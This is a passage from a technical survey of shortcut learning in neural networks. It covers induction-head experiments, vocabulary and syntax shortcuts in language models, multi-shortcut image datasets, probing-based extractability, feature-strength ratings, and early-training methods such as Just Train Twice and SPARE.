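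Each input was a sequence of tokens in which a special trigger token appeared twice. The model had to copy the token that came after the first trigger. It could do this with an induction head, an attention mechanism that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. It could also copy from a fixed position, because in every training sequence the number of filler tokens before the first trigger, ℓ, equaled the number between the answer and the second trigger. If ℓ is 3, the answer is always at position 5 and the second trigger at position 9, so a model could learn to copy from position 5 whenever it reached a trigger at position 9, without checking where the first trigger was.

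The conflict test used unequal numbers of fillers. With one filler before the first trigger and five after the answer, the second trigger is still at position 9, but the answer is at position 3. A model that relies on position copies the filler at position 5.

The researchers measured the diversity of the training set by

R = max(q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ/ℓ)

where q_ℓ is the share of sequences with ℓ fillers in each gap. If all sequences have the same ℓ, R is 1. If ℓ is equally likely to be any number from 3 to 8, R is about 0.27. Longer sequences lower R further. For six equally likely values from 8 to 13, it is about 0.21.

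A one-layer transformer provably learns to copy correctly for any gaps if R is low enough, and provably fails on some unequal gaps if R is too high. Both thresholds are proportional to 1/M, where M is the number of different trigger tokens.

The proof tracks two kinds of association in the attention weights. The positional shortcut needs a separate association for each gap length, such as from position 9 to position 5 or from position 11 to position 6, so spreading the examples over many lengths weakens each one. The induction head uses the same association at every length, from a trigger to the token after it, so all the examples strengthen it. R is approximately the strength of the strongest positional association divided by the total strength of the content-based one. With M triggers, the model needs a content-based association for each, which divides that total by M.

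Longer sequences also take more compute to process. The distribution that satisfies R ≤ 1/M with the least compute uses gap lengths from 1 to M, each with a probability proportional to its length. With four triggers, 10% of sequences would have one filler per gap, 20% two, 30% three and 40% four.

Experiments with the one-layer model matched the theory. Accuracy on unequal gaps tended to rise as the range of training lengths widened, and the range had to be wider when there were more triggers. A three-layer transformer trained in the usual way also moved from the shortcut to the induction head, but less abruptly. The theory covers a much simpler training process, with one large gradient step for each of two weight matrices. In the theory, each input also includes the previous token's identity, which an ordinary transformer would have to compute in an earlier layer.

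### A larger vocabulary

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, found a similar effect when they increased the number of different tokens. Their models saw three tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, followed by two new tokens, and had to add a third that completed the same pattern. After "cup tree cup, lamp fish", the right answer is "lamp".

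In some training sets, half the vocabulary appeared only in role A and the other half only in role B, so a model could identify the pattern from the third token alone. For example, if the third token was "cup" and "cup" appeared only in role A, the pattern had to be ABA. At test time, the researchers swapped the roles of the two halves, so a model that relied on these associations would choose the wrong pattern.

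Models trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed this test, although they were almost perfect on sequences that kept the training roles. Models trained with larger vocabularies passed it. Tokens predicted roles perfectly in both cases, so the shortcut was equally reliable. A larger vocabulary meant more associations to memorise, while the rule for comparing tokens stayed the same. Fully connected networks without attention showed the same effect of vocabulary size.

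The researchers also looked for an internal representation of the pattern. They changed the model's activity at the third token by subtracting its average for ABA and adding its average for ABB, or the reverse. If the model uses a representation of the pattern that is separate from the tokens, this change should switch its answer to the one the other pattern would give. In these tests, any token could appear in either role.

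When the models first reached 95% accuracy, the intervention switched 0% of answers for a vocabulary of 50 tokens, 5% for 100 and nearly all for 500 or more. Training on ten patterns instead of two raised the share of switched answers for 100 tokens to 95%. With small vocabularies, this share also rose sharply after much more training, so the models changed their method long after they became accurate.

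Li and Webb attribute the early solution to simple token statistics, but no token favoured either role in these training sets, so we can't tell from the failed intervention exactly what the models used instead. The test with swapped roles is clearer evidence of a shortcut. Model size also mattered. With a vocabulary of 50, a two-layer model took longer to become accurate than the usual 12-layer one, but by then the intervention switched about 96% of its answers.

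Both experiments suggest that diversity helps when it increases how much the network must memorise to use the shortcut. It can hurt when the intended solution requires more memorisation as a result, as happened when Kawata and colleagues added triggers in their experiments.

### Sentence patterns and subject areas

Text can state many different facts using the same grammatical patterns. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a particular pattern, described as a sequence of parts of speech, coincides with a particular subject area. One model answered "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has similar grammar but no meaning.

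To control the correlation, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 language models on 21,606 examples based on facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a book's genre, had its own sentence pattern. The researchers then tested the models with each fact in its usual pattern and in one from another subject area. They also replaced words with synonyms, antonyms or random words of the same part of speech, or paraphrased the whole sentence. For the version with 13 billion parameters, the shares of correct completions were:

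| Wording | Usual pattern | Pattern from another area |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | 84% | 50% |

The model did as well with antonyms as with synonyms, so its answers depended little on what those words meant. Changing the pattern roughly halved its accuracy, so it had not simply memorised which names go together. Increasing model size did not reliably reduce the drop, which, with the training wording, was 51 points for the model with 1 billion parameters, 41 for 7 billion and 54 for 13 billion.

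The result with random words is evidence against the claim that the models relied only on the sequence of parts of speech. The random words kept that sequence, but accuracy fell to 13%, which suggests that the models also needed the sentence to make some sense.

The evidence from models already in use is weaker. When classifying tweets as positive or negative, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy with synonyms was 85% for familiar patterns and 48% for others. GPT-4o's was 69% and 36%. But Shaib and colleagues counted a pattern as familiar for a tweet if the model answered correctly with it. A model that fails with one wording will often fail with a synonym too, so the method itself accounts for some of the gap. They also could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on this dataset, and they did not test reasoning models.

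They recommend varying the sentence patterns within each subject area. This agrees with the results on gap lengths and vocabulary, but their experiment did not test it, because the fine-tuning data used a single pattern for each kind of fact.

### Several shortcuts at once

Most of the image datasets discussed so far have one deliberate shortcut, but real photographs can contain several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, CVPR 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two deliberate shortcuts. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The shortcuts are the background, which is either urban or country, and an object next to the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow.

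The background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of training images, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. When they indicate the same type of car, that type is correct about 99.7% of the time. Images where both shortcuts fail are 20 times rarer than images where a given one fails, so the training data contain few images that could correct a network that uses both.

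A ResNet-50 trained in the standard way scored 97.6% on images with the same mix as the training set. Its accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background was mismatched, 11.2 points lower when only the object was, and 69.2 points lower when both were. Tests that change one feature at a time would therefore greatly underestimate how much the network depends on the two together.

The researchers then tried methods that use labels for one or both shortcuts to reduce reliance on them. The table shows how far accuracy fell below each network's score on the usual mix, in percentage points:

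| Training method | Shortcut labels used | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | object | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

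Reducing reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on the other, probably because balancing the groups by background makes the background useless for predicting the car but leaves the object a good predictor. The networks still did somewhat better than the ordinary network when both features were mismatched.

The ordinary network also relied more on the background shortcut than on the object shortcut at first. After one epoch, its answers on balanced images matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6% of the time. After the second epoch, both figures were about 71%.

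Li, Evtimov and colleagues found an unplanned spurious correlation in ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered a ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. The average probability it gave to "carton" rose by only about 7.6 points across all images, so the watermark must also have disrupted recognition in other ways.

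Correcting one shortcut could strengthen another here too. The researchers retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on images with altered textures. The network then relied less on texture, but adding the watermark raised its carton accuracy by 36 points, up from 30 before retraining. Changing an image's texture can leave the watermark intact or even make it stand out more.

One method trains a separate last layer for each kind of image alteration and combines their predictions. On UrbanCars, it reduced the drop in accuracy to 2.1 points for the background shortcut, 2.7 for the object shortcut and 5.9 for both together. The designer must know in advance which shortcuts to alter.

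## Can the winner be predicted before training?

Researchers have proposed several ways to predict which features, including shortcuts, a network will use. Hermann and Lampinen proposed basing the prediction on how easily a probe can read each feature in an untrained network. Lim and colleagues score how well a feature matches the patterns that the network's kernel favours. For pretrained language models, one method measures how hard each feature is to read from the model before fine-tuning (further training on a specific task), and another makes features compete in pairs and gives each one a rating.

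### Measuring how hard a feature is to read

The obvious measure is the accuracy of a probe, but a large probe can reach high accuracy by memorising. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels. As in the compression account of simplicity bias, a sender transmits labels to a receiver who already has the inputs. Here the inputs are a pretrained model's internal activations, and each label states which value of the feature an example has. The calculation has four steps:

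1. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without predicting them. With K possible labels, each one costs log₂K bits, which is one bit for a yes-or-no feature.
2. The sender and the receiver each train a probe on the labels transmitted so far. They use the same architecture and random seed, so their probes are identical.
3. The sender encodes the next block of labels with the probe's predictions. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂p bits.
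4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, roughly doubling the amount of data each time, until the receiver has every label.

The total is

L = t₁·log₂K − Σ log₂ p(y|x)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and p(y|x) is the probability that the latest probe gave to the correct label. The sum covers all the later examples. Nobody has to send anything, since the total follows from training the probes and adding up their losses.

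Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels and four blocks:

| Labels | Easy feature | Hard feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| 101–200 | 50 bits | 90 bits |
| 201–400 | 40 bits | 120 bits |
| 401–1,000 | 60 bits | 60 bits |
| Total | 250 bits | 370 bits |

By the last block, both probes predict equally well, so their final accuracy would probably be similar. The hard feature still takes 120 more bits because its probe needed more examples to predict that well.

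Voita and Titov tested the method on ELMo, an older language model. In one task, a probe had to read each word's part of speech from the model's activations. In a control task, each distinct word had a random part of speech, so the probe could succeed only by memorising words. At the model's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). The description length was 302,000 bits for the random labels and 173,000 for the real ones, correctly indicating that the control task was harder.

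The researchers then varied the size and depth of the probe. At that layer, accuracy favoured the wrong task in eight of ten settings, while description length favoured the right one in all ten. A different calculation, which explicitly counts the bits needed to transmit the probe's weights, gave similar results.

### Extractability and the number of exceptions

A short description length means a probe can learn the feature from few examples, so a network fine-tuned from the same model might learn it quickly too. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) treats probing in general as a way to measure a model's inductive biases. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) tested whether description length predicts which feature a fine-tuned model uses.

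They started from a puzzle about BERT, which had been fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It accepted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences contain the same words. This shortcut was right for 90% of the training examples with such an overlap. Yet probes could recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with more than 90% accuracy, so BERT had the information it needed to reject the shortcut but did not use it.

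Lovering and colleagues define a feature's extractability by its description length, with shorter meaning more extractable. They compare two features with the ratio

relative extractability = MDL(s)/MDL(t)

where MDL(s) is the description length of the spurious feature and MDL(t) that of the core feature. If the ratio is above 1, the core feature is easier to extract. Their hypothesis is that a model with a higher ratio needs fewer exceptions in its training data before it stops using the spurious feature. All the exceptions were examples with the spurious feature but not the core one. Training never included the core feature on its own.

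They first trained a small recurrent network, with no pretraining, on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. When the core feature was the presence of the number 1, the ratio was about 1.3, and the network made no errors once 0.1% of the examples were exceptions. When the core feature was that the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was about 0.001, and the network kept making errors even when a large share of the examples were exceptions.

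The description lengths of the hard features are easy to misread, however. Sending 200,000 yes-or-no labels without a probe takes 200,000 bits, but the rule about matching first and last numbers took about 398,000, because the early probes overfitted the small first blocks and made confident errors on the next ones. A length above 200,000 bits therefore indicates slow learning rather than a long rule.

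The task in the main experiments was to tell grammatical English sentences from ungrammatical ones, all generated from templates. In one case, the core feature was that the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature was that the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" leaves only the spurious feature.

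There were 20 such pairs of features. For each pair, the researchers fine-tuned models on about 2,000 sentences, with exceptions making up between 0% and 50% of them. They recorded the lowest share at which the model was almost perfect, and calculated its rank correlation with extractability:

| Model | Ratio of the two lengths | Spurious feature alone | Core feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 | 0.44 |
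| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | 0.14 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 | 0.48 |
| Recurrent network with pretrained word vectors | −0.58 | −0.49 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.08 |

The negative values in the first column mean that models needed fewer exceptions when the core feature was relatively easy to extract. For some pairs with high ratios, models used the core feature even when the training data contained no exceptions. The ratio was the best predictor of the three for every model, though for RoBERTa the spurious feature's length did almost as well by itself.

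The result for the recurrent network is the least secure. That network could learn only 11 of the 20 core features even with no spurious feature competing. In a summary of the work, Lovering and colleagues instead measure the outcome as average test performance over all shares of exceptions. The ratio's correlation with this average is 0.57 to 0.83 for the four pretrained language models but only 0.14 for the recurrent network.

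The researchers calculated the ratios without using the results of the contests, so all 20 pairs were new cases for the method. But the pairs came from only three grammatical phenomena, and a rank correlation can only be used to predict which of two pairs will need more exceptions, not how many either will need. Lovering and colleagues also note that they haven't shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. They suggest training a model on an intermediate task that makes a feature more extractable, to see whether the model then uses it more.

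To measure the core feature, Lovering and colleagues trained a classifier to tell sentences with both features from sentences with only the spurious one. Anyone using the method therefore has to collect exceptions to the spurious correlation, and could add them to the training data instead. Researchers usually train a probe on fixed activations, but Lovering and colleagues based their forecast on fine-tuning the whole model on each feature separately, much as Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on one feature at a time.

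### Extractability in reinforcement learning

Companies usually train language models further with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes text and receives a score instead of a correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) tested the hypothesis in that setting.

They gave GPT-2 the beginnings of film reviews to continue. If the prompt had the core feature, the model earned a high reward for a positive continuation, and otherwise for a negative one. A second language model judged how positive the text was. The table shows the six tasks, with the share of exceptions at which the model began to earn a high reward on prompts that had only the spurious feature:

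| Core feature | Spurious feature | Relative extractability | Exceptions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Starts with a dash | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating, such as 8/10 | The word "review" after the rating | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Starts with "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| Dollar sign, placed after any hash sign | Hash sign | 1.33 | none |
| Dollar sign, placed before any hash sign | Hash sign | 1.58 | none |
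| Starts with a dash | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | none |

The tasks are in exactly the order the hypothesis predicts. The first and last rows swap the roles of the same two features. The model had little trouble with the dash but great difficulty counting spaces.

For the 50% in the first row, Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt, which would earn a high reward on the exceptions. When half the prompts are exceptions, three quarters of all prompts call for a negative continuation. The model probably hadn't learned to count spaces, because its reward fell sharply on prompts with both features, which call for a positive continuation.

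In the task with ratings, more exceptions also led to a higher reward on prompts with only the core feature, but in most of the other tasks they did not. A model can therefore learn from exceptions that the spurious feature is not enough by itself, without learning to rely on the core feature. The researchers also discarded runs in which the model did badly on prompts with neither feature. They regard this as normal practice, but the results therefore describe only the successful runs.

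### Does extractability depend on the particular model?

Extractability can vary between models that differ only in their random seeds. *MultiContrievers* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) used description length to measure how easily a probe could read a person's gender and occupation from biographies encoded by 25 versions of BERT. The versions differed in their starting weights and the order of their training data, and the description lengths varied widely between them. A forecast based on one version may therefore be wrong for another.

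The researchers then trained each version to retrieve documents that match a query. This made both features more extractable and the 25 models more alike. Gender was still easier to extract, so by Lovering and colleagues' reasoning the models were at risk of using it as a shortcut. The models performed differently on queries about women and queries about men. But removing gender from the models' representations lowered performance on both kinds of query without changing the gap between them. The researchers conclude that the gap came from the queries or the documents.

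This shows that an extractable feature and a biased result can occur together without one causing the other. It was not a conflict test, because nobody had built a known correlation into the training data.

### Feature strength

A 2026 study of text classifiers took the second approach and estimated ratings from the contests themselves. Each contest used two features with two values each, such as language (Spanish or English) and kind of text (code or prose). In that contest, the classifier learned to separate Spanish code from English prose, so either feature alone gave the right answer. On the conflict test, which used Spanish prose and English code, the fine-tuned model classified by language.

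The study covered 37 features, including formality, use of questions, false claims, text in capital letters and a single inserted emoji. These form 666 pairs, and all four combinations of values were possible for 663 of them. For each of those 663, the researcher also trained with the correlation reversed, for example on English code against Spanish prose, which made 1,326 contests. A language model wrote most of the passages, and another checked that each had the intended values. A program added simple features such as the emoji. Passages in both classes covered the same topics.

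The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. They either fine-tuned the whole model to answer X or Y after reading a passage, or left it unchanged and trained a linear probe on its activations, averaged over all the tokens in the passage.

The margin m(A, B) measures the outcome of a contest between features A and B. It is the classifier's log-odds in favour of the answer that matches A, averaged over the two kinds of test passage in which A and B conflict. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds the classifier gives to one answer over the other. For example, if the log-odds in favour of the answer that matches the language are 6 on Spanish prose and 4 on English code, the margin for language is 5, or odds of about 148 to 1.

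The researcher found that one number per feature, called its strength, predicts these margins fairly well:

m(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B)

The researcher used least squares to find the strengths that best fitted all the margins. Chess ratings work in a similar way. If A beats B by 6 and B beats C by 4, A should beat C by about 10. Only the differences between strengths matter, so adding the same amount to every strength leaves the predicted margins unchanged.

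To test the strengths, the researcher left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the other pairs and predicted the missing margin:

| | Fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in margins explained (R²) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Winner predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| Triples in which A beats B, B beats C and A also beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |

Simpler predictors did much worse. Passage length predicted the winner 53% of the time, and topic and paragraph layout did no better than chance. A predictor that used only the words in the passages was correct about 67% of the time.

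These figures are for new pairs of features that had already been tested in other pairs. Each feature appears in about 36 pairs, so leaving one out still leaves about 35 from which to estimate the feature's strength. The test is therefore interpolation, and it provides no evidence about a feature that has not been tested against any others.

### Which features are strong

Language and leetspeak (replacing letters with similar-looking digits), which both change the whole text, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) and a writer's reference to being an AI were among the weakest. A classifier trained to detect lies would probably learn another feature instead if that feature coincided with lying in the training data.

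One possible explanation is that the generated lies were too subtle. The researcher tested this by intensifying the losing feature, for example by making every sentence in the passage false. On average, this moved the margin by 3.7 for fine-tuning and 0.22 for the probe. It reversed 58% of the close fine-tuning contests but none of the decisive ones, where margins ranged from 10 to 30. In a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, all these weak features became stronger under fine-tuning, especially harmful advice, but most still ranked near the bottom.

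The ranking for probes was almost the same in four other models, including Llama and OLMo, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 on a sample of 100 pairs. Rankings for fine-tuning were less similar, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.92.

### Why the probe's choice is easy to predict

For probes, a short calculation explains the ratings. Let a be the difference between the model's average activations for the two values of feature A, such as Spanish minus English, with feature B balanced. Let b be the same for feature B. Each is a list of numbers, one per dimension of the activations. If the effects of the two features simply add up, the two training classes differ by a + b, and a strongly regularised probe points roughly in that direction. On a passage where the features conflict, the activations differ from the overall average by (a − b)/2. The probe's output is then proportional to

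(a + b)·(a − b) = |a|² − |b|²

This is a difference between two numbers, one for each feature, so a feature's strength is proportional to the squared length of its activation difference. If the lengths are 3 and 2, the probe follows the first feature by a margin proportional to 9 − 4 = 5. Learning speed also depends on the square of a feature's size in the linear rule for gradient descent.

The probe measurements fit this account well. Even odd features, such as leetspeak and a random string of characters, were about as strong as expected from their activation differences.

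Fine-tuning was less predictable. Feature strengths in fine-tuning and in the probe had a rank correlation of only 0.63 across all 37 features, compared with 0.87 in an earlier version with 21 features. Much of the disagreement came from the features added later, mostly inserted marks and behaviours such as lying. Inserted words and symbols were stronger in fine-tuning than their average activations suggested. This may be because averaging over the whole passage dilutes the effect of a single word, while a fine-tuned model can learn to attend to that word. The researcher suspects something like this but could not confirm it.

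The activation difference at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, predicted fine-tuning strength better than the average difference over the passage. Its rank correlation with fine-tuning strength was 0.85, compared with 0.63 for the average.

When the prompt told the classifier which feature to use, the fine-tuned model usually relied on that feature more, even if it had previously favoured a competing one. However, it relied less on some of the strongest features when they were named. The probe's results barely changed, even though its input activations came from text that included the instruction, so naming a feature had little effect on how the model represented the passage. Predicting which feature a fine-tuned model will use therefore requires knowing the wording of the prompt as well as the features.

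### Where a single rating fails

The strengths predict the same winner whichever way two features are correlated, but in fine-tuning the winner sometimes changed when the correlation was reversed. The model used mood when it learned to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, but used confidence when it learned to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones. The winner also changed between sycophancy and hedging, and between argumentative structure and an inserted string.

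Such reversals were more common when the two features had similar effects on the activations, but the researcher found no reliable way to predict them. They almost never happened with probes. The formula for the probe implies this, because replacing b with −b leaves |a|² − |b|² unchanged.

The winner was also unpredictable when the two features were closely matched. In about 40% of fine-tuning runs on such features, the model gave the same answer to nearly every passage and used neither feature. Training again on the same data sometimes changed the winner. When the researcher extended the task from two correlated features to six, the rankings for probes and fine-tuning agreed less, so the ratings may not apply to data with several shortcuts, such as UrbanCars.

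The ratings do help predict how hard a shortcut is to correct. In another experiment, the researcher added one of the two conflicting combinations to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature, and tested on the other. For example, if language is the shortcut, the classifier might also be trained on English code, given the label for code, and then tested on Spanish prose. This corrected the shortcut in 69% of cases but failed systematically when the gap in strength between the features was above about 12.7.

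When the researcher added individual exceptions instead, the number of exceptions mattered more than their share of the data, as Marty and colleagues' compression account implies. Lovering and colleagues could not separate the effects of number and share because their training sets were all about the same size.

### How much to trust the ratings

An automated research system did much of the work on feature strength. The human author designed the experiments, wrote up the results, checked the system's reports and ran an automated reviewer. The author also confirmed on a sample that the released code reproduced the main figures, but did not review the code in detail. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, and gives the overall account about an 80% chance of being right.

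The author is most concerned about the generated passages, which received only spot checks. If the model that wrote them tended to change its style when lying, for instance, any contest with lying as a feature would also include style as an extra feature. Random errors in the code are unlikely to explain the ranking, given the high rate of consistent triples, but that rate would not reveal a flaw that affected every contest with a given feature in the same way.

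### Forecasting a new feature

A feature that has never competed has no strength rating. In principle, one contest against a rated feature would provide an estimate, which the formula could use to predict results against the other 36. Nobody has tested how accurate these predictions would be, and a single close or reversible contest could give a misleading rating. Contests against several features, in both directions, would be safer. If only one rival matters, running that contest directly is simpler.

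Measuring the activation difference doesn't require running any contests, only passing text with and without the new feature, balanced for the rival feature, through the model once. For a probe, the difference should predict the winner and the approximate margin. For fine-tuning, the correlation of 0.85 is encouraging because the activation differences were not fitted to the contests, so every feature was in effect a new one. But the correlation comes from a single small model, and the researcher compared more than one place to measure the difference.

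Measuring description length requires similar examples but more computation, because it involves training a series of classifiers for each feature. Its advantage is that Lovering and colleagues tested it against the amount of evidence a model needs, which matters more to someone deciding how many exceptions to collect. No one has compared the two measures on the same features, and the main test of each used data that the experimenters generated.

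All of these methods, including those that use an untrained network or its kernel, can only rank features that someone has already named. None would have found the Chinese watermark on ImageNet's carton images unless someone had first thought to measure it.

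## What do the first epochs reveal about the shortcut?

A network often treats majority and minority examples differently after only an epoch or two, as happened on Waterbirds. Researchers use these differences to find minority examples without labelling the backgrounds, and sometimes to discover a shortcut that nobody had thought to measure.

### Collecting the early errors

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses one network's early errors to train another. The method trains the first network normally for a limited number of epochs and lists the training examples that network misclassifies. It then trains a final network on the whole training set, with each listed example repeated several times.

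Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. The gains were smaller on two text datasets. Worst-group accuracy rose from 67.9% to 72.6% on MultiNLI, where negation words are the shortcut, and from 57.4% to 69.3% on CivilComments, where toxic comments more often mention certain demographic groups. On average, the method closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO, which needs a group label for every training example.

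The rates that Liu and colleagues report make it possible to work out roughly which Waterbirds images were on the list:

| Group | Training images | On the list | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 19% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 69 | 27% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 53% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 1% |

More than half of the listed images come from a majority group. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is because waterbirds are rare in the training set. Removing these images lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, whereas replacing every listed image with a random one from the same group had little effect (86%). The method therefore works partly by balancing the classes, and how many listed images come from each group matters more than which images they are.

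Training of the first network also has to stop at the right time. On Waterbirds, stopping after 40 to 60 epochs worked best. Liu and colleagues chose the stopping time and other settings using validation images with group labels. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was only 62.5%. About 120 labelled images were enough to choose the settings, but with half as many, worst-group accuracy fell to 76.0%.

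Frequently updating the list during the final network's training made the results worse. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% with an update every 10 epochs and 88.6% with one every 50. A likely reason is that once a network relies less on the background, its errors no longer identify the minority groups.

### Separating the groups by the network's output

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, calculated how the groups separate in a network with one hidden layer. Each input is the sum of a core feature vector v_c, a spurious feature vector v_s and random noise. A wide network of this kind behaves almost like a linear model in its first training steps. After t steps, the two features push the output towards class c by about

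core: Ct·|v_c|²·n_c/n

spurious: Ct·|v_s|²·(n_cs − n_c′s)/n

C is a constant, n is the number of training examples, and n_c is the number in class c. Among the examples with this spurious feature, n_cs belong to class c and n_c′s belong to the other class. The spurious contribution therefore grows with the size of the majority group.

In Waterbirds, suppose that Ct is 1 and both vectors have length 1. A waterbird adds 0.23 to the output, because 1,113 of the 4,795 images show waterbirds. A water background adds 0.18, and a land background subtracts 0.72. Without noise, waterbirds on water have an output of about +0.41 and waterbirds on land about −0.49, so a threshold between these values separates the two groups.

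The same calculation gives −0.59 for landbirds on water. Negative outputs mean "landbird", so the network classifies these images correctly but gets waterbirds on land wrong. This roughly fits the list of errors Liu and colleagues collected, which included 88% of the waterbirds on land but only 37% of the landbirds on water. A list of errors can therefore miss a minority group that could be identified from the outputs.

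With two equally common classes, the spurious feature contributes more than the core feature when |v_s|²(2α − 1) > |v_c|², where α is the share of majority examples. This is Fazla and Hashemi's condition for the spurious feature to be learned first, with strength measured as squared length. The spurious feature can separate the groups within a class without meeting this condition, because the core feature contributes the same amount to every example in the class. The difference between backgrounds only has to exceed the noise, which includes variation in the core feature.

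Yang and colleagues also analysed the nearly linear model at convergence. They define a feature's noise-to-signal ratio R as the size of its noise divided by the length of its vector. If the classes are balanced and the minority groups are very small, the core feature contributes at most about √2·R_s/R_c to the output for majority examples, where R_s and R_c are the ratios for the spurious and core features. If R_s is a tenth of R_c, this limit is 0.14, while the target output is 1.

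The proof assumes that there are more training examples than values in each input. Each Waterbirds image has far more pixels than the dataset has images, so only experiments can show whether the result holds for Waterbirds.

### SPARE

Yang and colleagues' method, SPARE (for "separate early and resample"), works as follows:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way for one or two epochs.
2. Within each class, divide the examples into clusters with similar outputs. A silhouette score, which measures how well separated clusters are, determines how many to use.
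3. Give each example a weight w equal to 1 divided by the size of its cluster, and make its chance of selection proportional to w^λ. The silhouette score also determines λ.
4. Train on batches drawn with these probabilities.

If the clusters matched the groups exactly and λ were 1, training would use each image of a waterbird on land about 19 times as often as each image of a waterbird on water, so the two groups would appear equally often. Each epoch still has the same number of examples, so training takes no longer.

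Yang and colleagues compared worst-group accuracy on four datasets, including a version of Colored MNIST with five classes in which colour matches the label 99.5% of the time:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | SPARE | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.0% | 74.5% | 83.0% | 78.5% |
| Waterbirds | 62.6% | 83.1% | 91.6% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 47.7% | 81.5% | 90.3% | 88.9% |
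| UrbanCars | 28.4% | 55.8% | 76.9% | 75.2% |

SPARE did better than group DRO on all four datasets without using group labels for the training images. It separated the groups after the first epoch on CelebA and after the second on the other datasets. The researchers chose the epoch using validation images with group labels, but they only had to search the first two epochs.

SPARE's worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. One table gives 76.9%, but another gives a drop of 8.9 points when both shortcuts are mismatched, which would put the accuracy at 87.7%. Both accuracies are well above the result for Just Train Twice.

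The researchers also searched Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, for a shortcut that nobody had named in advance. They trained a network from random weights and inspected its clusters at epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8. Many frogs were misclassified as insects, and one cluster of insects consisted of pictures with green leaves. This led them to the leaves as a shortcut, and heat maps indicated that the network still relied on them at the end of training.

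SPARE then raised accuracy on the minority group of frogs from 80.8% to 92.3%, and on the minority group of insects from 91.7% to 92.9%. But all the frog accuracies in the comparison are multiples of 1/26, after rounding. If the test set had only 26 of these frogs, the improvement amounts to three more images classified correctly.

### Scoring the two features separately

If the network learns the background first, an example's early loss mostly reflects it. An ordinary bird on the wrong background can therefore look harder than an unusual bird on a typical one. Fazla and Hashemi train two networks to give each photograph separate difficulty scores for the spurious and core features.

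One method deliberately biases a network towards the shortcut. After every epoch, it sets each example's weight to exp(−loss/median loss), so low-loss examples count more. An example with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, and one with three times that loss gets 0.05.

They then freeze this network and add the logarithms of its probabilities to the outputs of a second network during training. If the frozen network gives the correct label a probability of 99%, the combined answer is already right and the second network has little to learn. If it gives 1%, the second network has to overcome a deficit of about 4.6 in the correct label's score. The second network therefore learns mainly from examples where the shortcut doesn't predict the label.

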